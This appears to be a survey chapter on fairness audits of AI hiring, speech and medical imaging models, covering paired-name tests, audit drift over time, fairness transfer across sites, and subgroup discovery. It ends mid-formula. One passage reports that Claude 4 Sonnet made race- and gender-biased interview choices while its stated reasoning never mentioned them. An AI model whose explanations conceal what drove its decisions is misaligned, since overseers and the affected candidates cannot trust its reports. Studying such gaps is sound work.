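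Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to several leading language models of the time. They used applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and changed details that suggest an applicant's race or gender, such as the name. They found moderate disparities by race and gender, and the pattern stayed largely the same when they varied which application documents the models received and how the prompt described the task. Later audits would benefit from the same check, because a gap found with one prompt may depend on its wording.

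### What the comparison identifies

Write $D(x, z)$ for the model's decision on application $x$ with name $z$, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If $a$ is a name typical of one group and $b$ a name typical of another, the audit estimates

$$\tau = \text{average over } x \text{ of } [\,D(x,a) - D(x,b)\,]$$

The copies differ only in the name, so $\tau$ is the causal effect of the name on this model's decisions, for these applications and this prompt. The auditor doesn't need to know which applicants would have done the job well, so skewed outcome records can't distort the result.

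A model that keeps no memory between calls can judge the same application under two names, whereas an employer might notice the duplicate. This lets an audit use far fewer applications. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 applications per group if the applications are unrelated. If auditors submit each application under both names, and the name changes the decision for 12% of them in one direction and 2% in the other, about 110 applications are enough to detect the same 10-point difference.

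Effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in BBQ scores. If a model accepts 20 of 100 applications only under name $a$ and another 20 only under name $b$, $\tau$ is zero even though changing the name changes the decision on 40 applications. A report should therefore give both counts.

A name may also suggest age, social class or nationality, and the audit can't separate these from race or gender. The audit's $\tau$ also excludes the effects of other traits that differ between groups. If women in some field have more career breaks and a model marks down career breaks, the audit will miss the effect because both copies of each CV have the same breaks. A model with no name effect can therefore select very different shares of real men and women.

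The audit also covers only the model's output, while in many firms a person makes the final choice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked candidates with the help of simulated language models and tended to follow the bias in the advice. The headline of *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives one figure for how often this happens. Because the models were simulated, the experiment is evidence of how people respond to a biased tool, but it doesn't measure how biased real tools are.

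### Bias that appears when the prompt becomes realistic

In early audits, telling language models not to discriminate mostly eliminated gaps in how they treated different names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same with simple prompts, but the instruction stopped working when the prompts included details that a real employer might add.

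The researchers told each model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview a candidate. One set of tests used 111 real information technology CVs, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, and the results are averages over the four. For the realistic version, the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

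| Prompt | Models | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | Four open-weight models | Under about 2 points |
| With Meta's details, yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details, reasoning first | The same three | None measurable |
| As above, accepting only the top 10% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

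Among the open-weight models, the gap changed most in Mistral Small 24B, rising from 2 points to 11. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it, so it is not yet known which part of the added text matters.

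Averaging over the four anti-bias instructions hides some of the variation. The largest average gap was 12 points, but some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning on the 63 CVs where the decision changed with the name or gender. Each explanation looked reasonable by itself, and the bias showed only when they compared the two copies of each CV.

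Removing names does not fully solve this either. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks left names out and added membership of a college alumni group. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, did better than candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. But colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the gap alone is poor evidence that the models were reacting to race.

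For better evidence, they edited the models' internal states. At each step, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, $v$. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction $u$ in which these lists differed most consistently between Black and white candidates, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along it. They then moved every state to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

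where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. They made the same edit for gender. The college gap shrank to a low level, which suggests that much of it did work through race. The edit cost little general ability in three of the four open-weight models, though one, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points on a standard knowledge test.

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The prompts were only partly realistic, since most had no detailed job description. The experiments are strong evidence that a finding of no bias on a simple prompt may not hold for an employer's own prompt, but much weaker evidence about the size of the bias in any screening tool on sale.

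### Accents and faces

Some models now take recordings directly, so auditors can vary the voice instead of the name. A tester can change the name on a CV and leave the rest alone, but it is harder to change only the accent in a recording, because recordings of real speakers with different accents also differ in pitch, pace and microphone.

*VIBE* (2026) measures how far a model's mix of answers shifts with the speaker's accent, using a normalised distance that is zero when the mix stays the same. To check its main results, it repeats the test on L2-ARCTIC, a public set of recordings by 24 people with various first languages. The average distance was highest for giving advice (8.25) and lowest for reviewing job candidates (1.97), out of five tasks. Someone who tested only the hiring task would have greatly underestimated how much accent matters in the others.

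The models ranked similarly from most to least biased in the two collections of recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This is some evidence that the test measures a property of the models rather than the quirks of a few voices. The differences between particular accents are less certain because L2-ARCTIC has only four speakers for each first language.

The choice of measure can decide whether an accent effect appears. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model graded the answers that speech models gave to people with six accents. When it graded each answer separately, accent had no significant effect across the pooled models, but results differed between models. LFM2-Audio's answers to Southern British speakers scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its answers to Eastern European speakers, while the spread between accents in Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14.

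The pattern was clearer when the grader compared two answers side by side. Answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to every other accent. A win rate measures how consistently one answer is better but indicates little about how much better, since an answer that is always very slightly worse would lose every time. On respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties, so a test that looked only for rudeness would have found almost nothing.

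In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) paired identical audio with different faces, so any change in the rating must come from the picture rather than from differences between speakers. In Korean settings, the models rated speakers as more competent than the baseline with every face, and the increase was largest with white and Black faces. In English settings, the effect was reversed.

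### An audit repeated over 13 months

Even a well-designed audit describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to see how long its results stayed true. In the audit's venture-screening task, a model received a startup pitch along with the founder's name, pronouns and university, then decided whether to invest and how much.

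Facchini used 36 names to suggest a gender and one of six origins: white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Pairing each name with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology) gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Four models took part in the first round and six in the second. In the third, six models each judged six different pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls.

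Founders from elite universities received more investment than other founders in all 16 model runs that used the original pitch. Facchini reports this premium as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. It ranged from 0.17, a small effect, to 0.88, a large one. Women also received more than men in all 16 runs, with d between 0.07 and 0.54. Elite education is not a protected trait, and an investor might have sound reasons to value it. Facchini doesn't call the elite-university premium unfair, and chose it because it was large enough to track over time.

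The models themselves proved less durable than the premium:

| Audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
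| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can become outdated. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On October 8, 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in a changelog. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter or altering default settings. In both cases, the customer uses the same model name as before.

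After a year, GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could retest under its old name. Its premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, although the prompts were exactly the same. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so the model seems to have been stable in the short term.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is moderate. The fall in the premium is statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation, but not if the 36 names are treated as the sample (p = 0.59 after correction for multiple tests). The second approach is the fairer test of whether a result would hold for other names. Facchini relies instead on a joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, which gives p = 0.005, but this test uses an approximation that tends to make p-values too small with so few names. Facchini also didn't record in 2025 which model answered each call, and can't tell whether the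 provider altered its settings or quietly substituted another model.

The premium changed more, and in much less time, for some newer models. Between September and October 2026, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a single run, Sol's premium rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. One repeat per model is too few to tell how much of this is ordinary variation. An auditor who ran the test once would have missed the variation and reported error bars that were too narrow.

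The successors also show how a summary figure can mislead. Mistral's premium appears to have doubled when measured by Cohen's d, but the gap in euros fell slightly, from €24,084 to €19,691. Cohen's d rose because the new model's investments varied much less, with a standard deviation of about €39,000 instead of €106,000. DeepSeek's bias moved from how much funding founders got to whether they got any. Among founders who got funding, the gap between elite and other universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403, which would look like a large improvement on its own. But the gap in the share of founders who got any funding rose from 7 percentage points to 33.

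Customers often get less warning of such changes than they might expect. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documents of six providers and found none that guaranteed a stable model for a year, which is how long an employer can rely on one audit under New York City's hiring law. OpenAI and Mistral both state a notice period of six months for generally available models, but gave three months for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Facchini recommends recording which model produced each response and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a change. This would catch most product drift. Providers often don't give a date for version drift, so a customer would also have to rerun a small audit regularly.

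This is one author's study of one task with invented founders. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini didn't check what gender or origin people associate with them. There are only three names for each combination of gender and origin, so the results by origin are fragile. Facchini also developed the theory of expiring evidence after collecting the data from the first two rounds. These limitations cast little doubt on the elite premium, because every name appeared with all six universities and the premium can be tested within each name's results. But the study compared only three elite universities with three others, and a different task might produce less persistent effects.

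### Whether models or prompts explain the conflicts

Hiring audits have produced conflicting results about which group models favour. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington (2024) tested three models on CVs for nine occupations. The models favoured white men's names over Black men's names in all 27 comparisons, whereas Karvonen and Marks found the opposite a year later. This count does not show how large the preference was.

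The two studies used different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan's models converted CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranked the CVs by how closely they matched. Karvonen and Marks used chat models, which developers train to avoid discrimination, and told them not to discriminate. The results could conflict because of the training, the instructions or the task, so the conflict is not evidence that the direction of bias has changed in models generally.

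Facchini's third round comes closer to separating the model's effect from the prompt's, because every model judged every pitch. Averaged over the six pitches, the elite premium ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1. For each of the five models other than Sol, the largest premium on any pitch was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. In this task, the size of the premium depended on both the model and the pitch, but its direction hardly did. Some of the variation between pitches may reflect timing, since Facchini ran them in a fixed order.

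Race and gender effects seem more sensitive to the prompt. In tests by Karvonen and Marks on nearly the same models throughout, a racial gap appeared when they added company details, disappeared when they asked for reasoning first, and reappeared when they told the models to accept only the top 10%. They also cite a large audit by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1% to 2%. Facchini cites work by Tanlamai and colleagues in which an instruction to ignore discriminatory content widened a racial gap. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, the same models also gave opposite results in Korean and English settings.

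Part of the disagreement is arithmetic, because the size of a gap depends on how selective the prompt makes the model. Suppose a model scores every applicant, the scores follow a bell curve, and a name typical of group A adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the score. Only the cutoff changes between the rows below. The two groups are the same size, and the ratios are calculated from unrounded shares.

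| Share accepted overall | Group A | Group B | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points | 0.85 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.5 points | 0.70 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 points | 0.62 |

An auditor would conclude that the strictest prompt is the least biased if they reported gaps in percentage points, but the most biased if they reported impact ratios. Karvonen and Marks faced an extreme version of this problem when Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate under the top-10% instruction. This left almost no acceptances to compare, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Audits that collect scores as well as decisions avoid much of this problem.

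An audit's result can also depend on which outcome the tester counts. In a 2026 study that Facchini describes, Botelho and Wang had GPT models evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names. The models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win. Counting last places would therefore show an advantage for these founders that counting winners would not.

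An employer normally uses one prompt, so results for prompts like its own matter more than an average over many prompts, where gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

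## Tests across sites and in unlabelled subgroups

A model that makes equally few errors for two groups at one hospital may make more errors for one of them at another, even if it is unchanged. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well the fairness of chest X-ray models carries over to new sites. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital, varying the task, the demographic trait, the training method, the settings and the random seed. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For diseases, their fairness gap is the difference in miss rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80.

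Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Of 16 combinations of task and trait, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive one. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair on new data. The results involving race depend on a single outside hospital, because only one of the five collections records race.

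In some cases, models with smaller fairness gaps at one site also tended to have smaller gaps at another. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98. This doesn't show that the gaps stayed the same size, because the correlation would be just as high if every gap had doubled.

Another test measured how one model's errors changed when it was moved from Stanford's X-rays to Boston's. The model was meant to identify X-rays with nothing wrong, so a false positive meant telling an ill patient that they were healthy. The false positive rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap between them from 0.1 to 3.2 points. A model that is fair at its original site can therefore become unfair at a new one if the move harms one group more.

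This leaves a buyer with a poor basis for choosing a model. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait, models chosen for the smallest gap on the original data had larger gaps on the outside data than models chosen because their internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, which is too small for a rank test on 42 settings to produce. It probably comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and drawing more of them would shrink it further. Choosing models by their internal features may be the right advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than that p-value would normally indicate.

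Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, but a hospital might keep the one it was given. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models tested at new institutions usually still detected most ill patients but raised more false alarms. AUC fell much less than F1, a score that combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold.

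### Why fairness fails to transfer

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in two medical applications. The first was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on cases from 17 clinics in two US states and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among its top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

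They then tested three possible differences between the sites:

- The mix of patients differed. The median age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the United States.
- Patients of the same age and sex had different conditions. Three of the 27 categories showed a significant difference in frequency.
- The photographs differed even for the same condition, age and sex. Among older women with one common skin growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, though there were only 18 such cases in Colombia.

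Many methods for making fairness transfer assume that only one of these things changes, so none of those methods comes with a guarantee here.

The second application predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers took a model from general units and tested it in cardiac units at the same hospital. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from among the worst served in the general units to among the best served in the cardiac ones. A report that gave only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal and made the transfer look successful.

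Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8 but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

Equalized odds can survive a move if the change is simple enough. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for label shift within groups, where only the base rates change. Each group's true and false positive rates stay fixed, but its selection rate and precision can change. In this invented example, a disease becomes more common in one group only:

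| | Group 1 | Group 2, before | Group 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Precision | 63% | 63% | 80% |

The model still meets equalized odds but no longer meets demographic parity or predictive parity. With these error rates, demographic parity would still hold only if both groups' base rates had changed by the same number of percentage points. The theorem is useful to a clinic facing an outbreak of a familiar disease, but it wouldn't have helped in Colombia, where the photographs changed too.

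### Transfer across states and years

Until recently, researchers had little data for studying transfer outside medicine. More than 300 papers on fairness used UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US survey, to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing this cutoff considerably changes both the accuracy and the fairness gaps. Only about one in eight Black people and one in nine women in the dataset earned over $50,000, so a model could be accurate for these groups by nearly always predicting no. A standard model was 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, against 85% overall.

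"Retiring Adult" replaced the UCI Adult dataset with five prediction tasks built from newer census surveys, with separate data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018. When models trained to predict income in one state were tested in others, accuracy and demographic parity changed unpredictably and could improve or worsen. Adjusting a model to achieve parity in its training state didn't reliably preserve parity in other states.

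Fairness was more stable than accuracy over time. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates between racial groups hardly changed. This may be partly because demographic parity doesn't depend on true outcomes. As wages rose, more people with a given job and education would have earned more than $50,000, which makes a fixed model less accurate but doesn't change its predictions. However, Ding and colleagues report similar patterns for other criteria and don't settle the cause. The test was also mild, since it covered only four fairly calm years.

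Results from newer medical studies are mixed. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, lung-cancer classifiers performed equally well across race and sex in an outside group of patients. But in the study's own test data, the true positive rate for one outcome was 96% at one centre and 63% at another. Testing only by race and sex would not have revealed this larger gap between centres.

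Pooling data from several hospitals can also make a model look fairer than it is at any of them, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) checked for such effects with a method that measures the uncertainty of each prediction. The method's effect on a gap between groups was smaller when the researchers calculated it within each of 76 hospitals than when they pooled the patients. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three within-hospital effects was distinguishable from zero.

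A model whose performance drops at a new hospital may still work well there for patients like those it was developed on. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates outside patients who resemble the development data from those who don't. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity in every setting, though more steeply at some hospitals. A hospital that knows which patients the model suits can keep using it for them.

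### How SHIFT finds the people a move harms

Overall accuracy may fall by only two points between hospitals while accuracy for one group of patients falls by 15. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a testing method that searches for such groups and for an explanation in two stages. The user first sets the smallest subgroup worth finding, say 5% of patients, and the smallest loss of accuracy that matters.

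The first stage asks whether any subgroup of that size has suffered too large a loss. The program uses part of the data to estimate how often the model errs on each kind of person at each site, and picks out those whose results seem to have worsened most. It then tests that subgroup on data it has not yet used. There are two tests, because the loss in a subgroup $G$ has two parts:

$$\text{change in error} = \underbrace{E_1[Z_0 \mid G] - E_0[Z_0 \mid G]}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid G]}_{\text{different outcomes for the same inputs}}$$

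$Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the model's error rates for people with given features at the old and new sites, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the people at each site. Suppose that at the old hospital, 80% of a subgroup are simple cases with a 10% error rate and the rest are complex cases with a 40% error rate. The overall error rate is 16%. At the new hospital, half the cases are complex, and the error rate is still 10% for simple cases but 50% for complex ones, so the overall rate is 30%. The change in case mix alone would have raised the error rate to 25%, so it accounts for 9 of the 14 percentage points of the increase. The other 5 come from the changed relation between features and outcomes.

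If either test finds a harmful change, the second stage looks for the variables behind it. The program tests whether a change in each variable, or small set of variables, could by itself explain the loss in every subgroup, and flags those it can't rule out. A flagged variable is therefore a candidate for investigation, and a small dataset may produce many flags because it contains too little evidence to rule variables out.

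In simulations with planted subgroups, SHIFT detected a change in outcomes 56% of the time and a change in inputs 94% of the time. The better of two general-purpose tests detected them 26% and 46% of the time. SHIFT's accuracy in recovering the planted subgroup was 74% for changes in outcomes but only 42% for changes in inputs.

One case study tested a Nebraska model, which predicts who has public health insurance, on data from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a subgroup containing half of Louisiana's records. SHIFT flagged demographic variables, and the researchers updated the model only for that subgroup and those variables. This raised overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining the model for everyone raised it to 0.73. The error bars for the two results overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

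The other case study is more convincing because it identified a cause that people could check. A model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. In a subgroup containing 42% of the patients, it lost 15.4%. The main suspected cause was the number of emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they fixed this, the test for harmful changes in the inputs was no longer significant.

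*ShapShift* (2026) describes a related tool for explaining which subgroups account for a change in a model's average prediction, and tests it on 250 shifts between census datasets. Predictions can change for good reasons, such as a sicker population, so the tool serves a different purpose from SHIFT.

### Groups missing from the records

SHIFT's explanations depend on recorded variables. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines groups that had not been recorded. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers cases that look different and carry different risks. Hidden stratification is the presence of such unrecognised subsets.

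A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the same tube that can serve as a shortcut. The radiologist then labelled every case in the test set by hand. About 80% had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients. The team found similar differences in other X-ray tasks:

| Task and measure | Overall | A subgroup where it did better | A subgroup where it did worse |
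|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, AUC | 0.87 | With a drain, 0.94 | Without a drain, 0.77 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware, 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease, 0.76 |
| Hip fracture, true positive rate | 98.1% | Pertrochanteric fracture (upper thigh bone), 99.7% | Subtle fracture, 90.0% |

These differences vary in cause and importance. The original labels included only 60% of the degenerative joint disease, so labelling errors partly explain the model's low score on that condition. Missing it also rarely does much harm, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

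The drain problem also occurs in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six that learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports. According to the abstract, all six did worse without drains, but in the detailed results CXR-CLIP did not. This exception is not reassuring, because CXR-CLIP was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in the general test.

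An unlabelled subgroup can also create a performance gap between labelled groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, and found that the share of patients with chest drains differed by sex. Balancing the data for drains removed the significant difference between men and women. Adding more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex would not necessarily have closed the gap if those patients also had drains.

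Breaking down results by diagnosis can reveal some failures without a search for hidden groups. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five small open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two models found none of 432 collapsed lungs, while two others found 38% and 67%. The two that found none often described healthy lungs in fluent medical language. They also found none in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapse.

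The paper's title slightly overstates how much the average hides in this case. Those two models got only 53% and 52% of the questions right overall, which was already a sign of poor performance because always answering yes would have scored 50%. MedGemma-4B, the most accurate model, is a better example. Its overall accuracy was 70%, but it reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, in 95% of the X-rays that showed it and 68% of those that didn't.

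### What slice-discovery tools find

Labelling hidden groups by hand takes a lot of expert time. Slice-discovery tools are meant to save some of it by grouping similar inputs and flagging the groups, or slices, with many errors. In a simple version, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the list of numbers the model computes for each image just before its answer, and sorted the images in each class into two to five clusters with similar lists. They then looked for a pair of clusters that were far apart and had very different error rates. A person then has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

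This worked well for drains, which appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. It failed for the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 26% and 29% of the two clusters, and degenerative disease in 8% and 12%. Neither would have stood out to someone who didn't already know about it.

Larger tests with planted failures have also had modest results. In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced a tool called Domino and tested it in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice the model handled badly. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. It is useful for suggesting slices to investigate, but its failure to find a bad slice is poor evidence that none exists.

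Finding a slice also helps little unless people can tell what it contains. In a 2023 study, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two leading tools and asked them to predict where an object-detection model would fail. Participants did somewhat better with the tools than with a simple baseline, but they had trouble forming a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures.

Clustering may be worst at finding errors caused by how an image was taken. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in image quality. If the network's internal features no longer record that variation, a tool that clusters those features can't group images by it, even when the variation causes errors.

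Clustering can also produce groups that are not real. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn that a clustering program will divide even a uniform population into groups. They add that using the same data to find and test the groups overstates the evidence, much as picking the largest gap in a table does. The tester needs to describe the group and then collect new examples to test it, as with the subsets that OODSelect picks out.

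### Which groups practitioners worry about

Another way to find relevant groups is to ask the people who will use the model, but medical researchers seem to do this rarely. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI, of which 90% used demographic groups, most often sex and race or ethnicity. Only 19% used socioeconomic groups, 14% clinical groups and 5% groups based on equipment or institution. None looked at disability, which is legally protected in many places.

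They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups possibly at risk. Most of the groups were defined by clinical or socioeconomic factors. For a tool that discourages unnecessary blood tests, a clinician worried about patients who had recently bled and were restarting blood thinners, because a stable result could soon change. For a tool that reads heart traces, a developer mentioned young Black athletes, whose healthy hearts can produce patterns that look like disease.

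These are informed worries, but the study didn't measure whether the tools failed those patients. There is some evidence that such groups matter. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast-screening system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which performed fairly by race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain imaging and pathology subgroups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model that predicts prolonged opioid use and found that retraining improved the AUC but left disparities for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and those with severe additional illnesses. A standard demographic audit would not include the last two groups.

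Developers outside medicine have described the same difficulty. In interviews published by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues in 2019, a technical director said that the important division in automated essay marking might be between native and non-native speakers. A software engineer expected to learn about unfairness only after release, "if someone raises hell online".

Better metrics alone won't solve this, as the case of patients with limited English shows. Patients and a clinician at Stanford raised this group as a concern for the tool that predicts readmission, since someone who can't read the discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine and have to return to hospital. None of the 73 studies had tested this group. Hospitals often don't record language needs reliably, so an auditor would first have to get them to do so.

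## Hiring tools: what job-by-job records show

Pooling results across jobs can hide unequal treatment, just as pooling them across hospitals can. In this invented example, a screening tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
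| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job's impact ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but an auditor who combines the jobs gets a ratio of 1. Favoring other members of group B for job 2 does not help those who lost out on job 1.

A pooled ratio can also hide gaps that favor the same group in every job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of group A and 60% of group B for a warehouse job, and 40% and 30% for a finance job. If 35% of group A and 80% of group B apply for the warehouse job, and the rest apply for the finance job, the tool selects 54% of each group overall. The pooled ratio is again 1.0, although group B has the lower selection rate in both jobs.

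Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with the same rates for both groups. A group that applies equally to both jobs has a selection rate of 50%, while a group that sends 80% of its applications to the easier job has a rate of 68%. The pooled ratio is 0.74, and an auditor would look for a fault in the tool when the gap comes entirely from which jobs each group applied to.

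### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Until recently, outside researchers could not check whether this happens in practice, because vendors and employers hold the records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Unlike a paired-profile audit, these records show how a deployed tool treated real applicants.

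Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of people picked at random from its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The researchers count everyone else as rejected, because positions drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read the rest.

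Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had reported the same thing in 2023, and their finding was correct for the question they asked. The company had also tried to remove bias from each model before release. An outside study that it paid for examined seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

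US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, however, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation position by position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact against a group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and its gap from the most-selected group had to be statistically significant on a two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \ge 1.96$$

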